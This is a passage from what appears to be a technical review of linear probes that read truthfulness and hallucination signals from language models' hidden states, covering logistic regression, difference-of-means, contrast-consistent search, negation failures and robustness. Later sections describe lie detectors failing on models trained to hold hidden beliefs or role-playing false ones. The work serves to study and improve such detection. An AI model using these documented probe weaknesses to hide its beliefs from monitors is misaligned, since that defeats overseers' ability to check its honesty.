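1. **Collect labelled items.** Let the model answer up to 10,000 questions with known answers. Label an answer 1 if the accepted answer appears in it before any wrong alternative, and 0 otherwise. Leave out refusals.
2. **Choose a layer and a token.** Train a probe at each candidate place and keep the one that does best on held-back questions.
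3. **Store the hidden states.** Run each text through the model and save the vector at that place, which has about 4,000 entries in a model of 7 billion parameters.
4. **Fit a regularised logistic regression** that predicts the label from the vector.
5. **Score new answers.** Take the hidden state h at the same place in a new answer and compute w · h + b, where w and b are the fitted weights and offset.

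The fourth step minimises this loss over N labelled items, with hidden states h_i and labels y_i:

$$L(w,b)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[y_i\log\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)+(1-y_i)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum is small when the probe gives correct answers a high probability and incorrect ones a low probability.

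The last term is regularisation, which keeps the weights small. With 4,000 weights, a probe can perfectly separate 4,000 examples even if their labels are random, so without a penalty it also fits chance patterns in the training set. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) raised the average AUROC on chat models from 0.935 to 0.957 by using a penalty a thousand times stronger than the default of a common software library.

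The choice of layer matters about as much. In the same study, probes on other models averaged 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer for each model and dataset. The last layer mostly serves to predict the next token, which may be why probes do worse there.

### The difference of means

A simpler probe needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of the true items, average those of the false items, and subtract:

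$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\theta\cdot h$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this mass-mean probing. It also gives a corrected version that replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each class. The correction gives less weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

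Suppose that hidden states had just two entries. True statements average (0.5, 0) and false ones (−0.5, 0), so θ = (1, 0). Some other feature, such as how formal the sentence is, raises or lowers both entries together. Say that within each class both entries have a variance of 0.55, and their covariance is 0.45. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\theta=\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.45\\0.45&0.55\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5.5\\-4.5\end{pmatrix}$$

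The second entry alone carries no information about truth, but it varies with how formal the sentence is, so subtracting it from the first entry removes most of the effect of formality. If the data are normally distributed, this raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.95.

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. The corrected direction is then the better detector on data like the training data. But in the example, truth varies along (1, 0), and the corrected direction is 39 degrees away, so someone who wants to understand or change how the model represents truth may prefer the plain difference of means.

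### True statements and correct answers

Papers use "truthfulness" to mean two different things. A statement-truth probe scores a sentence that the model reads but did not write, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". An answer-correctness probe scores an answer that the model has just generated.

Researchers often create the false statements in probe datasets by replacing a correct value with a wrong one, which produces many sentences the model would be very unlikely to generate. These differ from the model's own incorrect answers, to which it assigned a fairly high probability.

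An answer-correctness probe can score well just by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong, without using any information about the particular answer. This shortcut doesn't work on a dataset that contains both a true and a false statement about each fact.

Marks and Tegmark study only statements. By their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value, and a false answer that a model gives because the user asked for one is compliance. A detector of incorrect outputs needs a probe that works on answers, so results on statements are relevant here only if they carry over.

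### Classifiers trained on labelled statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) mainly studied true and false statements. They wrote 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by replacing the correct value in a true sentence with a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

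Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It was not linear, though Lee and colleagues describe it as logistic regression. Its input was the model's hidden state at the end of the statement. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't rely on facts about one topic.

The probe reached an average accuracy of 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b at the best layers, compared with 50% for guessing. With Llama, it was most accurate on statements about cities (92%) and least accurate on those about chemical elements (69%). Asking OPT whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave an accuracy of about 54%.

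The classifier also did better than sentence probability on a few examples. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", which is longer and less common. The classifier gave the flat-Earth sentence a 3% chance of being true and the other sentence 62%.

To get closer to the detection task, Azaria and Mitchell then had OPT write 245 sentences making factual claims, each following on from a given true statement. Three people checked whether each sentence was true. Without further training, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on these sentences, depending on the layer. Its accuracy was only 56–64%, because it rated about 70% of the sentences as true when just under half were. Using some of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold raised accuracy on the others to 65–71%.

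Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same figures. They suspected that the false statements were too easy to detect ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion"), so they made harder ones. For each fact, they computed the model's perplexity on every possible false version and drew from those whose perplexity was about as low as the true statement's, or lower. The classifier's accuracy for Llama-2-7b fell from 83% to 74%, or to 77% when the classifier was also trained on the harder statements. Much of the original result therefore holds for plausible falsehoods.

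Servedio and colleagues also tested the classifier on the model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Even when trained on such answers, the classifier had an average accuracy of only 56–59%. Each of these questions has roughly as many correct answers as incorrect ones, so the difficulty of the question doesn't help the classifier. The result suggests that probes for answer correctness succeed partly by recognising hard questions. However, the two models were small and old, and the classifier took its input from the end of the text, where Orgad and colleagues had already found a weaker signal than at the answer itself.

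### Searching for the direction without labels

When people can't answer a question reliably, their labels may be wrong, and a probe trained on those labels may learn the mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true.

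For each yes-no question, CCS makes a contrast pair, one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and takes the hidden state of each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the word itself. Finally, it fits a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average over all pairs of

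$$\underbrace{\bigl[p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\bigr]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second part penalises the probe unless it gives at least one of the texts a low probability. The pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, while (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0.01.

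But (0.1, 0.9) also has a loss of 0.01, so the method can split the answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test data and reported the better accuracy, so their evaluation used labels for this last step.

They tested six models on ten datasets, which they turned into two-way choices, including the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news stories, story endings and common sense. The probes scored supplied answers, so this was closer to statement truth than to the correctness of free answers. The averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the datasets:

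| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice, adjusted so that both options are equally common | No | 67.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same hidden states | Yes | 83.7% |

CCS also stayed accurate when the model's answers got worse. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states therefore seem to contain knowledge that the model's output doesn't show. The drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy may have come from the prompt's unusual format rather than the false answers, because Burns and colleagues found that a prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

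It is less clear that CCS finds knowledge in particular. Its loss is low for any feature that takes opposite values in the two halves of a pair, whether or not the feature is related to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the loss doesn't single out knowledge, and reports experiments in which CCS found other features instead and methods that ignore the logic of negation did about as well. Burns and colleagues likewise got 70.1%, almost the same as CCS, by taking the direction in which the differences between paired hidden states vary most. On three datasets of correct and incorrect texts, Lee and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.537 for CCS, against 0.952 for logistic regression with labels.

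### One direction for many topics

Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a model might represent truth because doing so helps it predict the next words. A false sentence tends to be followed by different text from a true one, perhaps a correction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a one-layer toy model can learn to represent truth in this way. In its training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, and its predictions improved.

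Marks and Tegmark looked for a truthfulness direction in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used only linear probes and simple, uncontroversial statements, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. To find which hidden states to probe, they copied states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checked which ones changed the model's judgement. Apart from the states that held the city's name or the final verdict, those that changed it were at the end of the statement, including the full stop.

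If the model has a general truthfulness direction, a probe trained on one topic should work on others. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements comparing numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Transfer was weaker in the smallest model. How well such probes handle negated statements is a separate question.

Truth probes might have learned to separate likely text from unlikely text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training other probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on datasets where true statements were more likely than false ones, but worse than chance on some datasets where they weren't. Likelihood therefore can't explain everything the truth probes learned. Because their true and false statements were simple, however, Marks and Tegmark couldn't distinguish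 truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

"The Geometry of Truth" also tests whether the directions affect what the model does. The experiment added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it labels a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions from statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 when added to false statements and 0.90 when subtracted from true ones. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and 0.19, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. In the largest model, the two directions had similar effects.

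The intervention is weaker evidence for a truth direction than it appears from these numbers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means between likely and unlikely text, which involved no facts, scored 0.70 and 0.54. The test used Spanish translations, whose truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so shifting plausibility alone may account for much of the effect.

### Reading the answer itself

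Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from ten datasets freely, in full sentences such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier studies had usually probed the hidden state at the end of the text or the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues probed it at the exact answer tokens, here "Hartford", and predicted correctness much better.

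The table gives AUROC for two chat models on trivia, on identifying the person a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics. The first two rows use the lowest logit among the tokens, a score that needs no training.

| Score | Mistral-7B: trivia | Pronouns | Maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole reply | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
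| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the end of the question scores 0.72 to 0.82. The model has not started its answer at that point, so the probe can only be estimating whether the model is likely to get the question right. Probing at the answer tokens scores higher, and that gain, which is large on mathematics, must come from something about the answer.

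Part of the gain comes from measuring at the exact answer rather than from the probe. On trivia with Llama, the lowest logit at the exact answer reached 0.79, only 0.04 below the probe. On the pronoun task, the lowest logit was barely better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.93.

To find the exact answer in a reply, Orgad and colleagues searched for the accepted answer and, if it wasn't there, asked a language model to pick out the short answer. Correct and incorrect replies to open questions therefore went through different procedures, which might have slightly helped the probe tell them apart. A detector in real use has no accepted answer to search for, but this seems manageable, because the models could pick out their own short answers 95–99% of the time in a check on 1,000 trivia questions.

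Another experiment removes question difficulty as a factor. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from Mistral-7B and chose the one that the probe scored highest. The chosen answers were more accurate than the model's usual answers on all three tasks. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions that the model rarely or only sometimes answered correctly. The probe could therefore often tell a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question, which is hard to reconcile with the 56–59% that Servedio and colleagues found. The two groups' choice of where to take the hidden state probably explains some of the difference.

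Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict how a model's answers to a trivia question would vary over 30 samples. The probes were good at identifying questions with more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). This suggests that confident errors are harder to detect from the hidden states than guessing is, although the experiment didn't test error detection directly.

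### How much of the signal is a difference of means

Many later detectors replaced the linear probe with more elaborate networks. Lee and colleagues asked whether the extra machinery was necessary. They took Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and three datasets that supply both correct and incorrect texts: TruthfulQA answers, and dialogue replies from HaluEval and FaithDial. The models processed these texts but didn't write them. The averages over the nine combinations were:

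| Linear score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means alone | 0.834 |
| Difference of means with a covariance correction | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with regularisation | 0.952 |
| Any direction, after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |

The 0.499 in the last row would have come out near 0.5 on any data, so it doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the signal is mostly a shift in the mean. Removing the direction gives both classes the same average, and the best linear predictor is then a constant, by a theorem that Marks and Tegmark quote. In the two-entry example above, removing the first entry also leaves an AUROC of 0.5, although the second entry had helped raise the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.95.

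The 0.834 is better evidence, since a single untrained direction isn't guaranteed to do so well. The covariance correction closes 73% of the gap between the difference of means and regularised logistic regression, so most of what the difference of means lacks is an allowance for unrelated variation, as in the example. A neural network with 256 hidden units stayed within 0.002 of logistic regression in every combination, and none of twelve more complicated designs beat it. A linear probe seems to be enough, at least on this kind of data.

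In a small test on one model, Lee and colleagues also shifted hidden states along the difference-of-means direction while the model answered a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Accuracy differed by 0.058 between the two ends of the range of shifts, a larger change than any of ten random directions produced. Shifting along the logistic regression direction had almost no effect, much as Marks and Tegmark had found in their 13-billion-parameter model.

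### Why paired texts give higher scores

An AUROC of 0.952 is higher than most tests on a model's own answers give. These are the main results for the different kinds of text:

| Study | Target | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Statement truth | Template statements | 71–83% accuracy |
| Servedio and colleagues, Llama-2-7b | Statement truth | Plausible template statements | 74–77% accuracy |
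| Lee and colleagues | Truth of supplied texts | Paired correct and incorrect texts | 0.952 AUROC |
| Azaria and Mitchell | Statement truth | Sentences the model wrote | 0.66–0.76 AUROC |
| Orgad and colleagues, trivia | Answer correctness | The model's free answers | 0.83–0.85 AUROC |
| Servedio and colleagues, trivia | Answer correctness | The model's answers, half of them right | 56–59% accuracy |

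Paired texts make the task easier. The correct and incorrect texts cover the same questions, so the topic varies in the same way in both classes, which makes it easier for the probe to find what separates them. The incorrect texts also come from a person or program that set out to write, or at least collect, something wrong, and a probe can learn any regular habit of style or content this leaves. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as the main cause, since length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61, but many other habits are possible.

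How they split the data may also contribute to the result. Their version of TruthfulQA has 4,135 texts for its 817 questions, about five per question. Their folds balance the labels but don't keep the texts for one question together, so a probe may have been trained on some answers to a question and tested on others.

When a model generates its own answer, it writes an incorrect one only if nothing in its computation steered it away strongly enough. The errors that remain are therefore likely to be those whose internal representations resemble those of correct answers. False statements supplied to the model have not been selected in this way.

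Lee and colleagues tested whether their direction carries over from supplied answers to the model's own. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B answered the TruthfulQA questions, getting 447 right and 370 wrong. A probe on supplied answers reached 0.943, but the difference of means from those supplied answers scored 0.477 on the model's own, slightly worse than guessing. It was also nearly perpendicular to the difference of means from the model's own answers, with a cosine similarity of −0.095. A score on supplied texts therefore can't replace a test on what the model writes. The model's own errors can still be detectable, since Orgad and colleagues detected many such errors with probes trained on free answers.

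## Whether probes read truth or something that goes with it

A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct may have learned to detect truth. It may also have learned to detect something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed. Researchers who use probes to find out what a model knows rely on an argument with three steps:

1. A probe can predict from hidden states whether a statement is true or an answer correct.
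2. The hidden states therefore encode truth or correctness.
3. The probe therefore reads what the model takes to be true.

The first step is an experimental result that many studies support. The other two need more than accurate predictions. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. Someone who reverses his predictions will make accurate forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys stocks based on his own. A probe likewise learns to turn hidden states into accurate labels, whatever the model does with those states.

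Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

The last condition is a problem for detecting errors because a probe that perfectly read a model's beliefs would catch its lies but rate its misconceptions as true. Evidence that probes miss misconceptions therefore counts against the second step but not necessarily the third.

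### Negation

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but leaves most of the words the same. Levinstein and Herrmann used this to test Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which they rebuilt for LLaMA-30b. They turned "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, and did the same to other statements about science and companies. About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives accuracy across the three layers they tried:

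| Training statements | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, other topics | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| Affirmative, all topics, plus negated ones from the other topic | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the classifier still picked up some information about the negated facts but tended to label true statements false and false ones true. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that it had learned a feature that matches truth only on affirmative statements. The second row is weaker evidence than the first because the training data for the test on negated facts contained 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so the classifier could fit most of its training data without learning how negation works.

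Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. They model the hidden state of a statement as

$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false statements in both forms. The polarity direction t_P also separates them, but with the sign reversed for negated statements.

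Among affirmative statements, truth moves the hidden state along t_G + t_P, and that is the direction a difference-of-means probe learns from them. Among negated statements, truth moves it along t_G − t_P. The effect of truth on the probe's score for a negated statement is therefore

$$\tau\,(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\tau\,\bigl(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\bigr)$$

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P and backwards if t_P is longer. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance.

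Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to separate t_G from t_P. *Truth is Universal* reports that a detector built this way was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations together with their negations. The direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on the affirmative and negated statements separately. In 15 models, it also scored 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 other statements. The failure on negation therefore comes largely from the training data, and researchers can fix it.

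### Early layers and harder tasks

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers ranked negated statements correctly.

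The lengths of the two directions account for this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a general fact about how models represent truth.

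For these statements, the polarity direction reflects whether the city and country belong together. The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 whenever the city and country don't match. An early-layer probe could therefore be detecting that "Paris" and "France" go together, before the model has taken "not" into account. Such a probe may need little from the model, since a classifier that sees only which words a text contains can match early-layer probes.

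Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check. Probes did almost perfectly on statements that combined two facts or counted how many of two cities were in a given country. With three cities the AUROC fell to about 0.8, and longer lists lowered it only slightly further. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. Similarly, probes worked on single arithmetic operations such as 37 + 15 = 52, but a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

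This is weaker evidence against the argument than the failure on negation. The model reads each statement once and can't write down intermediate results, so it may never work out whether a long sum is correct. Burns and colleagues say their method requires a model that can evaluate the truth of its input and is actually doing so. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could judge the statements themselves. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the result.

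Asking the model to judge a statement can change the truthfulness direction that a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Without "Answer:", they stayed close to the originals. Replacing the question with random words changed the directions less than the question did. One explanation is that a probe placed after "Answer:" partly reads the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to write. This would also explain why probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without the question but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it.

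### Errors that come from associations

An association between two names can also make a model give a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps with some questions about him, but it can also lead a model to say that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is mistaken, because he taught there.) A model asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born has no such association and might guess "Portland".

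Cheang and colleagues hypothesised that the Chicago error would look like correct recall inside the model and the Portland error would not. To test this, they had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They sorted the wrong answers by masking:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the distribution P over the next token.
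2. Run it again with attention to the subject's name blocked, so that the end of the prompt can't draw on the name, and record the new distribution Q.
3. Measure how far the two distributions differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(P,Q)=H\Bigl(\frac{P+Q}{2}\Bigr)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

4. Compare the result with the average divergence for correct answers. If a wrong answer has a larger divergence, label it an associated hallucination. Otherwise, label it unassociated.

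H is the entropy. The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and log 2 if P and Q have no tokens in common. A large value means the prediction depended heavily on the name.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The first three rows are probes, trained separately for each kind of error:

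| Signal (Llama-3-8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

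The probes found nearly all the unassociated errors, where the model was guessing, but did poorly on errors that came from associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and only indirectly whether the answer is right. The hidden states for correct answers and associated errors overlapped almost completely, while those for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse one kind of error, it learned to refuse 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

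Part of this contrast follows from how the errors were sorted. By definition, unassociated errors depend less on the subject's name than the average correct answer does, so a probe can find them by measuring that dependence. The threshold probably also separates confident answers from uncertain ones, because blocking the name can't change the prediction much if the model already spread its probability over many names. Associated errors would then mostly be confident errors, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.49 for answer probability.

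Cheang and colleagues recognise that their sorting guarantees a difference in attention. As a separate check, they corrupted the hidden states of the subject's name and of the last token. This strongly changed the model's predictions for correct answers and associated errors, but changed them much less for unassociated errors. So the similarity between associated errors and correct recall isn't only a product of the sorting.

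These results are a serious problem for the second step of the argument. If hidden states encoded correctness itself, a probe trained on associated errors should detect them well, but the best probe reached only 0.69. That is clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond recall. The third step is less affected, because a model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may well represent "Obama was born in Chicago" as true. A probe that detects what the model represents as true should then rate that answer as true.

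### Unfamiliar wording

Truth doesn't depend on spelling or word order, so a robust representation of truth should survive changes to both. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was. For one family with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how rare the statements' word sequences were in that data.

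Most tests of this kind train a probe on ordinary statements and try it on altered ones. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so a low score means the truth was harder to find in the hidden states, not just that an old probe no longer fitted. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on the original true and false statements was at least 0.96. It fell steadily as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the statements less familiar. Translation lowered the AUROC even more, although it didn't raise perplexity.

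On a set of exam questions, the decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the whole set. It was largest for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, and smallest for Gemma-3-4B. Some topics, such as sociology and marketing, declined less than others, such as world history, but familiar topics weren't reliably more robust.

Negation was an exception. Probes trained on negated statements did as well as those trained on the originals, so Haller and colleagues attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the trained classifier rather than to the model's representations. The finding also fits the two-direction account, in which true and false negated statements separate just as cleanly, but along t_G − t_P.

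The decline shows that the signal for truth depends on familiar wording, but not that probes detect familiarity instead of truth. P(True), the model's own judgment of the statement, fell even faster than the probes did. The simplest explanation is that the model often failed to connect the altered sentence with the fact it had learned, which left less signal for any probe to detect. Heavy typos and machine translation errors may also have changed the meaning of some statements.

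The controls for plausibility used by Servedio and colleagues and by Marks and Tegmark also suggest that probes don't just detect likely text.

### Probes trained without labels

People can only label statements whose truth they can settle. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or predictions about the minimum wage, so the remaining true statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say. A probe could learn any of these properties and get the same score as one that learned truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) avoids labels but has a similar problem.

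Many features besides truth give a low CCS loss. Stricter logical tests would rule out some of them, but not a property such as "true and commonly believed". The probabilities of this property and its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", add up to 1, as the loss requires.

The loss alone therefore can't determine which feature CCS finds. In the experiments of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, CCS found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. This explains why CCS can work on one dataset and fail on another. It finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the two halves of each pair.

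Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on plain statements and their negations. The loss was close to its minimum, but accuracy was only 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score because the labelling can be reversed. The probe on one layer gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect "not".

Burns and colleagues recommend subtracting each group's average, which was supposed to prevent this. The subtraction works better for a linear probe, because it makes the probe's average score the same in both groups. The small neural network that produced these figures can still use other differences between the groups. But Levinstein and Herrmann got similarly poor accuracy with the other designs they tried.

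### True according to whom

Even if a probe tracks truth in ordinary text, the third step requires it to read what the model itself represents as true. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that better calibration explains many cases where a probe is right and the model's output is wrong. The probes were often better calibrated on uncertain answers, but didn't give more answers that were both confident and correct. A fitted classifier can be better calibrated even when what the model represents doesn't conflict with what it writes, so these cases aren't necessarily the sign of hidden knowledge that some researchers take them to be.

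A probe's output also depends on the surrounding text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) examines how far this output behaves like a conditional probability, the chance that a statement is true given the text before it, and finds that truth directions are sensitive to that text. This isn't necessarily a defect, since a good reader should take new evidence into account, but it means that a probe's output may reflect what is true in a story rather than in the world.

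*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models role-playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. They did especially badly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that the prompt didn't indicate which answers were incorrect. The study, which Bürger co-authored, calls for training data in which truth varies independently of other concepts.

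Another difficulty is that researchers usually can't check what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to have hidden beliefs, which could be confirmed in their written reasoning. Two probes and a classifier based on token probabilities had worked on models that were prompted to lie, but all three did much worse on the trained models. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though it had an advantage because the beliefs had been checked in the same reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

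Testing Harding's second condition, that the model must use the pattern, requires experiments that change the hidden states. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed the model's verdicts, but a direction derived from likely and unlikely text had similar effects. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) report in *How Context Shapes Truth* that steering along their truth vectors reliably flips a model's output. They computed each vector as the difference between the model's hidden states when it was told to support a statement and when it was told to refute the same statement. The vectors may therefore control which instruction the model follows, whether or not it represents the statement as true.

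### Whether a correlate is enough

Even if most of these objections are right, a probe can still be used to find incorrect outputs, because it is enough to detect something that correlates with errors. Whatever the probes of Cheang and colleagues were measuring, they separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC above 0.9, and guesses made up 84% of Llama's errors in that study.

Researchers can also rule out individual shortcuts by balancing affirmative and negated statements, matching true and false ones for plausibility, or comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A probe that passes several of these controls is more likely to work on new data. No set of controls can rule out every property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, because some coincide with truth in almost all the statements that people can label.

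A detector that relies on a correlate of truth can do well on average and still fail completely on one kind of error. In Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, on associated ones. Weighted by how common each kind was, the average is about 0.80, although one error in six was associated. That share was higher for the most popular subjects, where 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so about three errors in ten were associated. Users probably ask about well-known people more often than obscure ones, so a test set full of obscure names would make a detector look better than it is in use.

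## Why probes fail on datasets they were not trained on

Probes do best when the test questions come from the same dataset as their training examples, and mostly do poorly on others. Results on other datasets are a better guide to how useful a probe will be, because someone who deploys a detector rarely knows what people will ask.

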